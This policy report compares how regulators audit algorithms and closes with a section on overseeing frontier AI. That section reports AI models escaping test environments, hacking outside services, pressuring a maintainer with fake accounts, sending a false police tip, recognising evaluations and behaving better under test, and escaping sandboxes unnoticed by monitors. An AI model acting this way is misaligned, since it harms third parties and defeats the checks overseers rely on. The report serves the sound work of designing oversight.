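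In July 2023 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics, asked regulators how they were adapting to AI. It later published their replies in *AI and Public Standards*. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) devoted a chapter to regulators' powers and resources. The report drew on desk research, two expert roundtables, legal analysis and a survey of the public. In *Artificial intelligence*, the think tank Institute for Government doubted that the government's plans to build up regulators' capacity would be enough. In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop AI skills and tools.

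These inquiries help show what regulators feel they lack, and a regulator that asks for help probably needs it. They are much weaker evidence of what a regulator can do, because it may stress its weaknesses to get a larger budget or play them down to avoid criticism, especially if its reply will be published under its name. Even a headcount can depend on who answers. During the Toyota affair, for example, there were conflicting counts of the electrical engineers at the American road safety regulator.

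Even honest survey answers can mislead, because people who cannot recognise a faulty audit do not know how many they have let through. If a survey had asked DCWP in the spring of 2025 whether it could review bias audits, it could have truthfully answered that it had checked 32 companies and found one problem. That answer would have sounded reassuring, and only a second reading of the same files showed that the reassurance was unwarranted.

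A better test would give several inspectorates the same case file, containing faults the testers already know about, and count how many each one finds. Computer scientists compare auditing methods this way in the laboratory. If the file had 17 known faults, an inspectorate that found 15 would clearly be better than one that found 1, but the difference between 9 and 12 could easily be luck. The testers would also need to settle beforehand which faults were real, and nobody has done that yet in New York.

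## Comparing the ways agencies share experts, data and powers

New York's consumer department could have asked the city's technology office for help with its bias audits, but it did not. Other inspectorates do borrow skills, and they have arranged this in five main ways. The arrangements differ most in who can make a company hand over data:

| Arrangement | Examples | Who can demand a company's data |
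|---|---|---|
| Experts borrowed for one case | NASA's engineers at NHTSA, a monitor for Google in France | The agency that brought them in |
| A specialist police unit on call | Italy's financial police, the Carabinieri's labour unit | The police and the agency, each under its own law |
| A pooled expert unit, which serves several regulators | France's PEReN and, more loosely, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency | The agency that asked for help |
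| A forum of regulators | The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, the Dutch algorithm coordinator | Each member separately |
| A lead AI authority beside sector bodies | Spain's AI agency, Germany's network regulator, Italy's cybersecurity agency | The lead authority, and the sector bodies in their own fields |

### Experts for one case

NASA reviewed Toyota's code for the American road safety regulator, whose own staff could not have done it. An agency can also use outside experts to check that a company is complying with a remedy. In 2020 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, ordered Google to negotiate with press publishers over payment for their content, and in 2021 it fined the company €500 million for not complying. In June 2022 it accepted five-year promises from Google and approved a consulting firm, Accuracy, to monitor them. In March 2024 it fined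 Google another €250 million for breaking some of those promises, including the one to cooperate with the monitor.

Accuracy, the monitor in the Google case, could not punish the company for withholding information, but the authority could. The Garante had no monitor at Foodinho and relied on the company's own tests. Monitors suit large cases with many promises to check, but they are too expensive for most labour inspections and may take their knowledge with them when the job ends.

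### Police units on call

The Garante relied on a privacy and technology fraud unit of the financial police for its visits to Foodinho, and the joint Milan reports on delivery platforms relied on the Carabinieri's labour unit. Italian privacy law lets the Garante call on other state bodies for help. These units are much larger than most technical teams. For example, 492 Carabinieri work on labour inspection.

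They are good at entering premises, questioning people and copying records before anyone can delete them, but less suited to working out what the records mean. The Garante itself set out the flaws in the query behind Foodinho's expert report in its decision, and prosecutors in Milan needed technical consultants to analyse Glovo's pay formula.

### Pooled units: PEReN and the European centre

France created the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN) to give its regulators a shared team of programmers and data scientists. PEReN had about twenty staff around 2021, according to the Ministère de la Culture. Three ministers supervise it jointly, and it signs an agreement with each authority it helps. The agreement with the competition authority covers source code, audits of algorithms and support for investigations, according to the Autorité de la concurrence (2021).

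One of PEReN's partners, the employment platform authority ARPE, has to know which companies it covers, but delivery and ride-hailing companies register under many different industry codes. PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023* describes a tool that searches public data on mobile apps for likely platforms and leaves the legal decision to ARPE's lawyers. ARPE used it to prepare the voter lists for the May 2024 elections of workers' representatives.

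PEReN also analysed the figures on pay, working time and waiting time that French platforms must publish. It found gaps, partly because the companies report the figures themselves and may define the terms differently. Glovo and the Milan prosecutors are disputing the same kind of definition. PEReN could point out the problem but not order a platform to recalculate.

Its other work includes a tool that measures misleading cookie banners for the data protection authority, CNIL, and one that saves influencers' short-lived posts for the consumer protection service, DGCCRF. The second was still in testing, but many inspectorates need a way to save evidence before it disappears.

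PEReN mostly tests platforms from outside. Its *Rapport d'activité 2021* cites the Volkswagen case as a reason for unannounced checks that do not depend on the company. These black-box tests check whether an algorithm meets a particular criterion.

PEReN also has a limited power to collect public data for its own experiments. A 2024 law extended this power to cover providers of AI systems, and a decree in the Journal officiel (2025) specifies the collection methods. However, PEReN must notify the platform first and may use the experiments only to inform thinking about regulation. For a surprise check that could lead to a fine, it has to work for an authority with its own powers.

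The main limit is that projects have to wait for experts. PEReN had about 70 projects in 2023, three times as many as in 2021, and had reached its target staffing while demand kept growing. If it had 25 experts that year, each project would get about 16 weeks of one person's time. Michael Barr and three colleagues spent about 18 months reviewing Toyota's code. A similar review would occupy four of those 25 experts for as long.

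PEReN and its partners choose projects once a year. They weigh each project's value against the work involved, check that the partner's legal powers allow it, and prefer tools that several agencies can use. This is sensible for a small team, but it disadvantages an inspector with an urgent case about one company. PEReN says the system works as long as enough partners can plan ahead. The labour cases also compete with very different requests. In 2025, for example, PEReN helped the telecoms regulator Arcep study how much energy AI prompts use.

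The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in 2023, mainly serves the European Commission, providing scientific expertise for its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. The Commission's Joint Research Centre hosts it. The centre analyses the largest platforms' risk assessments and inspects their systems when the Commission requires it, according to IAPP's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency opens* (2023). Technology Times reported a planned staff of 30 to 40.

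This gives the centre's experts, unlike PEReN's, a permanent link to an enforcer that can demand data. But the Commission issues its decisions in its own name, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much the centre contributed to a case. A labour inspectorate also has no right to the centre's help. The centre and PEReN share methods, and in February 2024 they held a joint hackathon in Brussels on studying platforms' algorithms.

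### Forums of regulators

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the regulators for competition, communications and financial services. It is a voluntary body with a small central team and no powers over companies. In 2022 it published joint papers on the harms of algorithms and on how to audit them, and in 2024 it began a one-year trial in which companies could get a single informal answer to a question from all four regulators.

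This helps with the second task of an audit, comparing a system with a rule, because members can agree on what their different laws require of the same software. But the forum has no labour, equality or health regulator, so it was not the right body to decide who should test Babylon's chatbot.

Since 2023, a department of the Dutch data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms. The government set it up after the childcare benefits scandal, with a budget of €1 million in the first year, planned to rise to €3.6 million by 2026. It reports regularly on the risks of algorithms and brings other inspectorates together, but it cannot order them to open a case.

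France chose something between a forum and a single digital agency. Renaissance Numérique's *Numérique : l'urgence d'une interrégulation efficace* (2025) attributes the choice to the specialised knowledge of existing regulators and a tradition that makes centralisation difficult. The 2024 law created a network that includes CNIL, ARPE, the competition authority and the telecoms regulator. The network can ask PEReN for analysis, including on technical questions that none of its members can answer.

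### The ICO's audits of recruitment tools

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO, a privacy regulator, took on a labour matter by auditing companies that make AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job applicants. It can order compulsory audits, but it chose to ask for volunteers.

The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The audited companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and the rest in part. The ICO's announcement (2024) refers only to "several" companies, so readers can't tell from it how much of the market the audits covered. The ICO excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, such as emotion detection in video interviews.

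The auditors mainly read policies and design documents and interviewed staff. This was enough to find serious problems:

- Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, such as sex or ethnicity.
- Some guessed candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to check for bias.
- One company promised to keep people's profiles for a year but restarted the clock at every update, so it kept most of them indefinitely.
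- One had not formally tested its tool's accuracy before launch and relied on its being "at least better than random".

The ICO did not list running the tools among its main methods. An auditor who reads a company's bias tests can find a bad method, but may miss a bias the tests did not look for.

The ICO (2024) also kept the volunteers anonymous, removing the companies' names when it released the 42 advisory notes in response to a freedom of information request. It argued that naming volunteers could make other companies reluctant to take part or speak openly. That concern is reasonable, but without the names, neither an employer nor a rejected applicant could check whether the employer had bought one of the tools that filtered candidates. The applicant would have to take a discrimination claim to an employment tribunal, because the ICO does not enforce equality law. Companies that expected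 a bad result could also decline an audit.

It is also unclear how far the ICO checked the remedies. In its announcement, the ICO said it had confirmed that companies implemented the recommended actions. But according to the full report, it went back to certain organisations with significant outstanding risks and confirmed only that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" the recommendations. One audited company quoted in the announcement was still "actively working" on them.

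The ICO took the same approach with employers. More than 30 spoke to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. The ICO concluded that many employers were probably letting software alone make some hiring decisions, without all the safeguards the law requires. It then wrote to 16 organisations, which promised to act on its recommendations, according to *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). The ICO described the exercise as "not an audit or investigation".

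Open Rights Group (2024), a campaign organisation, had already complained that such assurance work distracts the ICO from enforcement. On the available evidence the criticism is fair, because the ICO now has reason to believe that many employers are breaking the rules and has not named them. But a fine would not necessarily have worked better. Foodinho made no significant changes after its first fine, whereas the British companies at least agreed to make some. The ICO's approach would have been stronger if it had followed the voluntary round with compulsory audits of companies that had declined.

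### Lead authorities and national models under the AI Act

Three countries illustrate the idea of a lead authority, though each gives it to a different kind of organisation.

Spain created a new agency, AESIA, to supervise AI. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reports that it has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. Its early work has been mostly guidance, some of it based on a government trial with 12 high-risk systems. Germany plans to rely on the Bundesnetzagentur, which has about 3,000 staff, mostly working on energy, telecoms, post and railways. It is to host a centre whose AI specialists other authorities can consult, which would make it partly a pooled unit. Italy's 2025 AI law gave market surveillance to the national cybersecurity agency, with financial supervisors responsible for their own sector. The cybersecurity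 agency hired its technical staff to protect networks, but judging a recruitment tool takes knowledge of discrimination law.

None of the three has had much opportunity to audit a hiring tool, because the high-risk duties start only in December 2027. In Spain the data protection authority acted first, because the GDPR already applied. In September 2026 it formally warned a company about a planned AI tool for screening CVs, according to AEPD's *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026). For the next year, the data protection authority will probably have more to enforce against hiring software than the agency Spain created for AI.

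A September 2026 comparison covers all 27 EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, counts 72 bodies with duties under the Act and sorts the countries into three groups:

| Model | Share of countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Federated: existing sector regulators share the work | 67% | France, Ireland, Italy, Sweden |
| Centralised: one main body | 26.7% | Germany, the Netherlands, Spain |
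| Not yet settled | 6.6% | Bulgaria, Iceland |

The groups are less distinct than the percentages suggest. Austria, Belgium and Estonia are in the centralised group, although none of them had named an authority in the Future of Life Institute's June count. *Emerging models of national competent authorities under the EU AI Act* (Parisini and Dervishaj, 2025) used documents available in April 2025, when 19 member states had taken no formal legislative step. It described Cyprus's plan, which relied on two existing bodies, as centralised, but Cyprus is not among the eight countries that Cabas Arráiz puts in that group. The plan may have changed between the two works, or they may define "centralised" differently.

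Neither comparison measures how well an institutional model works. Parisini and Dervishaj acknowledge that they studied formal documents, not operations, and Cabas Arráiz counts bodies, not staff or cases. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge* that officials in March 2026 saw national contact points and stronger EU-level coordination as the most promising remedies for fragmented supervision, but saw no quick solution.

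In September 2025, DGCCRF and DGE (2025) set out a draft division of responsibilities for France that follows a federated model with a pooled unit attached. CNIL would supervise AI in hiring and managing workers, the banking supervisor would cover financial services, and PEReN and the national cybersecurity agency would provide technical support to all the authorities. Labour inspectors would not supervise hiring tools.

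### Evidence collected under another law

Agencies often cannot simply share files, because the law that lets an inspector demand a document usually specifies the purpose. In France, an amendment at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, includes text on PEReN's agreements that limits the use of an authority's data to the stated purpose and requires PEReN to protect its confidentiality within its own team. So although agencies share PEReN's experts, staff who analyse a platform's records for CNIL cannot pass what they learn to the competition authority. The text partly solves this by letting an authority take named PEReN staff under its own command for a case.

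Moving evidence from an administrative case to a criminal one is harder still. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had denied the businessman Ernest Saunders a fair trial because prosecutors had used answers that government inspectors had legally forced him to give. The court distinguished forced answers from material that exists regardless of what the suspect wants, such as documents seized under a warrant. This makes logs more useful than explanations in a software audit. A manager's compelled account of how an algorithm works may support a fine but be unusable against that manager in a criminal court, while a copied database is more likely to be usable in both cases.

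An agency may also have to interpret another agency's law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany's competition authority could consider whether Facebook's use of data broke the GDPR, but that it had to cooperate with the data protection regulators and could not contradict their existing decisions. A labour inspectorate that relied on a privacy breach in its own case would probably face similar requirements.

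Privacy law can also restrict the data that a discrimination audit needs. The ICO concluded that guessed gender or ethnicity is not accurate enough for monitoring bias and does not comply with data protection law. Outside auditors often have only names to guess from. A better source, according to the ICO's report, is an optional survey in which candidates state these details themselves for bias monitoring only. An auditor can use the answers if the company collected them before the audit and enough people replied.

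### Confidentiality inside one agency

Giving both jobs to a single body does not remove these limits. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions under privacy law, and the AI Act also made it their market surveillance authority. Wiewiórowski (2026), who heads the supervisor, explains in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* that it created a separate unit for AI and was considering new rules for cooperation between its two roles, because confidentiality and strict limits on access to information still apply between them. A single body can at least write such rules without having to negotiate them with another agency.

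The supervisor's early enforcement was also voluntary. It asked the institutions to check whether they used any banned AI practices and report back, and none reported any. This is weak evidence of compliance, as was the small number of complaints to New York's line, because an institution that misunderstood the ban would also have reported nothing.

### Parent companies abroad and cases nobody opens

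Foodinho could decline to answer questions about its Spanish parent, and the Garante could not search the parent's Barcelona offices on its own. The GDPR lets data protection authorities from different countries carry out joint inspections, and the European Labour Authority, an EU agency, can help labour inspectorates arrange joint visits. Both need the host country's cooperation. At a 2025 event hosted by Renaissance Numérique, an official of France's DGCCRF argued that only joint European action has enough weight to change global companies' practices.

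At the same event, a CNIL official warned that more laws bring more regulators and more complexity. One risk is that each agency assumes a case belongs to another, as happened to some extent with Babylon's clinic and chatbot. This could recur under France's draft scheme, which assigns hiring to CNIL and vocational training to DGCCRF, so software that selects apprentices could plausibly belong to either.

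Equality bodies' right to obtain documents through the market surveillance authority helps once they have decided to investigate, but it does not require either agency to open an investigation. The apprentice who suspects that the software rejected them because of their age would still need one of the two agencies to accept the complaint. A rule could require the agency that receives the complaint to either investigate it or get the other's written agreement to take over, and it would take few resources to adopt.

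## What the record implies for oversight of frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, can cause trouble before they release anything. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post.

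### Who can inspect a frontier developer

The EU's AI Office has the widest powers. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order the company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and adds that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. Under Article 92, the office may evaluate a model if the documents leave doubt about compliance or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, and its access can extend to source code.

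It enforces broad duties. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights.

So far the office has worked mostly through documents. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission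 could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the government's technology department, has the skill to test frontier models but no power to make companies provide them. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI did test a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic made the decision both times.

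AISI's own testing has also gone wrong. In July 2026 it found that an earlier model, Mythos 5, had taken actions against real people during a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted, and it has since tightened the security of its tests.

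Two American states have laws aimed at frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest ones to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send that office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law protects whistleblowers, but it gives no official the right to enter a laboratory or test a model.

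New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which investigated the Apple Card. The department will collect developers' filings and report on them every year, while the attorney general will bring any lawsuits. Developers don't need a licence from the department, so it will not have the power over them that it has over banks.

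Three proposals before the US Congress go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. None is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force.

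### METR at Anthropic

The deepest outside look at a frontier developer that is publicly known in any detail came from METR, a private non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and studies their risks. METR had already reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 and found its evidence inadequate (METR 2026). Anthropic's summary of a survey of how its staff used its models counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests.

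METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, included about fifteen interviews, and was unpaid. METR staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

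METR examined how much AI now speeds up the development of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

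Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove details that could help other developers speed up. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but not what had been redacted. News reports mostly carried a single figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, says that the company is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

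The access was still useful because it let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of the company's own indicators gave 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

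METR's work completed the first task of an audit and part of the second. METR established roughly what was happening and compared it with a threshold the company had written for itself. It could not leave evidence for a court, and nobody had asked it to check a remedy. The Garante, by contrast, had the legal power to publish the weights of Glovo's excellence score, and did so even though the company disputed most of its case.

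### Which conditions for a successful audit hold

The audits of couriers' apps, cars, banks and insurers went better under some conditions than others. Six of them bear on frontier models:

| Condition | Where it helped | Does it hold for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| A stable system | Banks' credit models | For each version, if someone keeps a copy |
| Recorded outcomes | DoorDash's pay records | For everyday use, but not for rare disasters |
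| Injured people who can testify | Glovo's riders | Only when the harm reaches outsiders |
| A clear legal threshold | Limits on diesel emissions | Seldom |
| Standing presence | The ECB's supervision of banks | Not for any public body |
| Power to stop the product | Cruise's suspended permits | In the EU, for models on the market |

The frontier models Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all appeared within about half a year, so a developer could easily replace a model during an audit as long as METR's. But a trained model is a file of numbers, so a regulator could order the developer to keep every version, along with its filters and instructions. Inspectors could then repeat a test years later, which nobody can do with the ranking system that Glovo abolished.

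Developers can log what people ask and what the model answers, so records of ordinary use are plentiful. They are much less help with rare failures. In AISI's hacking exercise, the fault appeared in about one run in five, so 43 runs would almost never miss it. A fault that appears once in 1,000 runs would show up in a set of 43 only about 4% of the time. Banks solved a similar problem by keeping data from past crises, but AI developers have no such data for disasters that have not yet happened.

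When a model attacks someone, there are witnesses. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pestered could describe what happened, and so could Hugging Face. But nobody outside the company directly experiences a speed-up in research or a model becoming harder to supervise. Only employees can witness those changes, so the EU's whistleblower channel and California's protections are more important than they look.

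The lack of a clear threshold is probably the hardest gap to fill. Volkswagen's Jetta emitted at least 15 times the legal limit, so small measurement errors made no difference. Suppose a law required extra safeguards once AI had doubled the speed of a company's research. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 falls on both sides of that threshold. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, its contribution would be a speedup of about 1.8 times, which is below the threshold. A company could contest a fine using only the regulator's evidence.

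No public body has a standing presence at a frontier developer. The EU has the power to stop a product, which can be more effective than a fine. Volkswagen, for example, confessed after the EPA refused to certify its cars for the next year. But a recall would probably not reach a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory in California, and some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 involved such models.

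### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's cars passed their official tests because their software recognised the tests, and frontier models now often suspect that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

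The 96% figure measures how often the model raised the possibility of a test, not how often it cheated. A car that recognised the test always changed its behaviour, but a model can suspect a test and carry on as before. The figure also lacks a comparison with ordinary use. If the same model suspected a test in 90% of its ordinary jobs, its suspicion would hardly help it tell tests from real use. However, AISI's earlier work suggests that models could tell the difference, since every model in one set of tests could reliably do so when asked.

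Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states on transcripts from its own audits. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about how much the choices changed or in which direction. An audit is too favourable if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, but could be too harsh if the model plays along because it thinks the scenario is an exercise.

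The other is a small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. If the result held more widely, an auditor whose test was recognisable as a test would measure about a fifth of the real rate.

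The method is much like what California's regulators did to Volkswagen when they changed the laboratory routine and saw emissions rise. More realistic tests are like driving the car on the road. AISI built a test setting that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company, and found that models considered that they might be in a test much less often than in a standard setting.

Responsibility is harder to assign for AI models than it was at Volkswagen, where engineers wrote software to recognise the test and managers hid it. A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, through training on text that discusses AI tests and practice on tasks that resemble them. Investigators may therefore find no line of code responsible and no employee who could confess. Laws that punish false statements are also of little use, because the developer may be as misled by its own tests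 as the regulator is, or may disclose the problem, as Anthropic did by publishing the 43% figure.

The remedy is also harder than it was for Volkswagen, which could rewrite or remove the offending software. A developer that trains a model not to mention tests may end up with one that still recognises them but no longer gives any sign of it. An inspector who checked the repair by counting how often the model mentions tests would then wrongly conclude that it had worked.

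Road tests also had the advantage of measuring what leaves the exhaust pipe, which a car cannot hide. Auditors of AI agents have relied on reading the model's written reasoning and watching its actions, and both methods are becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to supervise are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found some weakening faster than they had expected. For example, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes.

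In another of AISI's experiments, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, so monitoring still has some value.

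### Harms in use and hazards inside the developer

Some harms arise when a model is used, as when a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice or a model rejects a job applicant because of age. Sector regulators can catch many of these harms because the hospital or employer has records, the person can complain, and the law already forbids the result, whether a fixed formula or a frontier model produced it. They rarely need to know how the developer trained the model.

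Other hazards arise inside the developer or during testing. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) lists several incidents from 2026 besides the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, and outside researchers discovered the attack only months later. Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department. Google's Gemini broke out of a testing company's environment and hacked several businesses. The victims were not customers, and most had no way of knowing that a model was responsible.

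A labour inspectorate, bank supervisor or medical device regulator would have had no reason to open any of these cases. Police can investigate a break-in after it is reported, but an inspectorate is supposed to find the weakness beforehand. That would mean checking how the company isolates its models, how it reads its logs and how its staff respond to alarms. These questions concern the workplace as much as the model, so they would be familiar to a factory inspector.

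Some hazards may not produce any incident. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study based partly on 25 expert interviews, identifies more than twenty ways in which current methods of supervision could degrade. It warns that some of this loss could go unnoticed because many important properties are not routinely tracked. A duty to measure them and keep the results would give later inspectors records to examine.

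A fault that a developer misses in its laboratory can reach every hospital and bank that uses the model. A health regulator that sees the same strange error at three hospitals therefore needs somewhere to refer the case.

### Extending the sector regulators

The British government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) argued against a new AI regulator because it would confuse and undercut existing expert bodies. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, made a similar case for the United States in *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* (2023). He proposed giving federal agencies the power to subpoena information on algorithms in their own fields and to write rules for the most important ones.

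The best argument for this position is that what counts as an error depends on the field. Inspectors needed labour law to see what was wrong with Deliveroo treating a strike as an absence, and banking law to tell which average of default rates was correct. Sector bodies can also start now. The Dutch regulators fined Uber under the GDPR before the Platform Work Directive's deadline, and Spain's data protection authority warned a company about a CV tool more than a year before the AI Act's hiring rules apply.

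The record supports relying on existing inspectorates to police harms from the use of AI, provided they can get information from companies further up the supply chain. Uber Eats' subcontractors could not explain how its algorithm assigned orders, and a hospital will know even less about a language model it rents. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting an authority ask the AI Office to obtain information about the underlying model that the authority needs but cannot get itself. Relying on existing inspectorates does nothing about hazards that arise inside the companies developing the models. Wider powers also would not have helped New York's consumer department, which missed most of the potential problems in audits it already had.

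### Pooling the experts

Aitken, Leslie and their colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute proposed a common hub where British regulators could share knowledge of AI. The case for pooling is stronger for frontier models than for delivery apps, because a few companies supply the same models across sectors. One team could test a model once and share the results with the health, finance and labour regulators, which lack the staff to question the developer separately.

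France's PEReN shows that such a unit can be useful but soon has a queue. PEReN can rely on its partners' powers to demand data, whereas AISI has no agency behind it that can compel a developer to cooperate. Anthropic would have found it much harder to refuse over Mythos 5.1 if AISI had been working for a regulator with the AI Office's powers. Pooling also fails if regulators don't consult the unit, as happened with New York's technology office, so the law would have to say when they must.

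### Creating a dedicated regulator

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, argues that frontier models need their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to stop people misusing a released model, and models can spread quickly once others copy or steal them. The paper calls for safety standards, reporting to regulators and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. Only a body with this remit would have clear responsibility for hazards that arise inside a laboratory. Requiring its approval before release would give it the leverage that the EPA had over Volkswagen.

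The FAA's experience with MCAS shows that a remit is not enough. The agency had engineers and approval powers, but it still missed what the system did because it relied on Boeing's description. A new AI regulator would also depend on the developer to say what was new. Placing its evaluators inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would help because they could read internal chat and test logs without knowing in advance which document to request. They would need to rotate, because staff who spend years in one company's offices may adopt its views.

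Staffing is the more immediate problem. The ECB could borrow model specialists from national authorities, but few governments have specialists in frontier models to lend. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and co-authors, compared nine auditing regimes in other industries and concluded that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI. The AI Office's evaluation unit started with 36 employees.

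### Accrediting private auditors

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence for private auditors. In eleven weeks, with fewer than three full-time people, it examined the company more deeply than any government inspector is publicly known to have done. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators and make companies buy their services. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, calls for outside auditors to verify developers' safety claims using deep and secure access. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited check of one system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's work would not reach the top level, because Anthropic chose which requests to grant.

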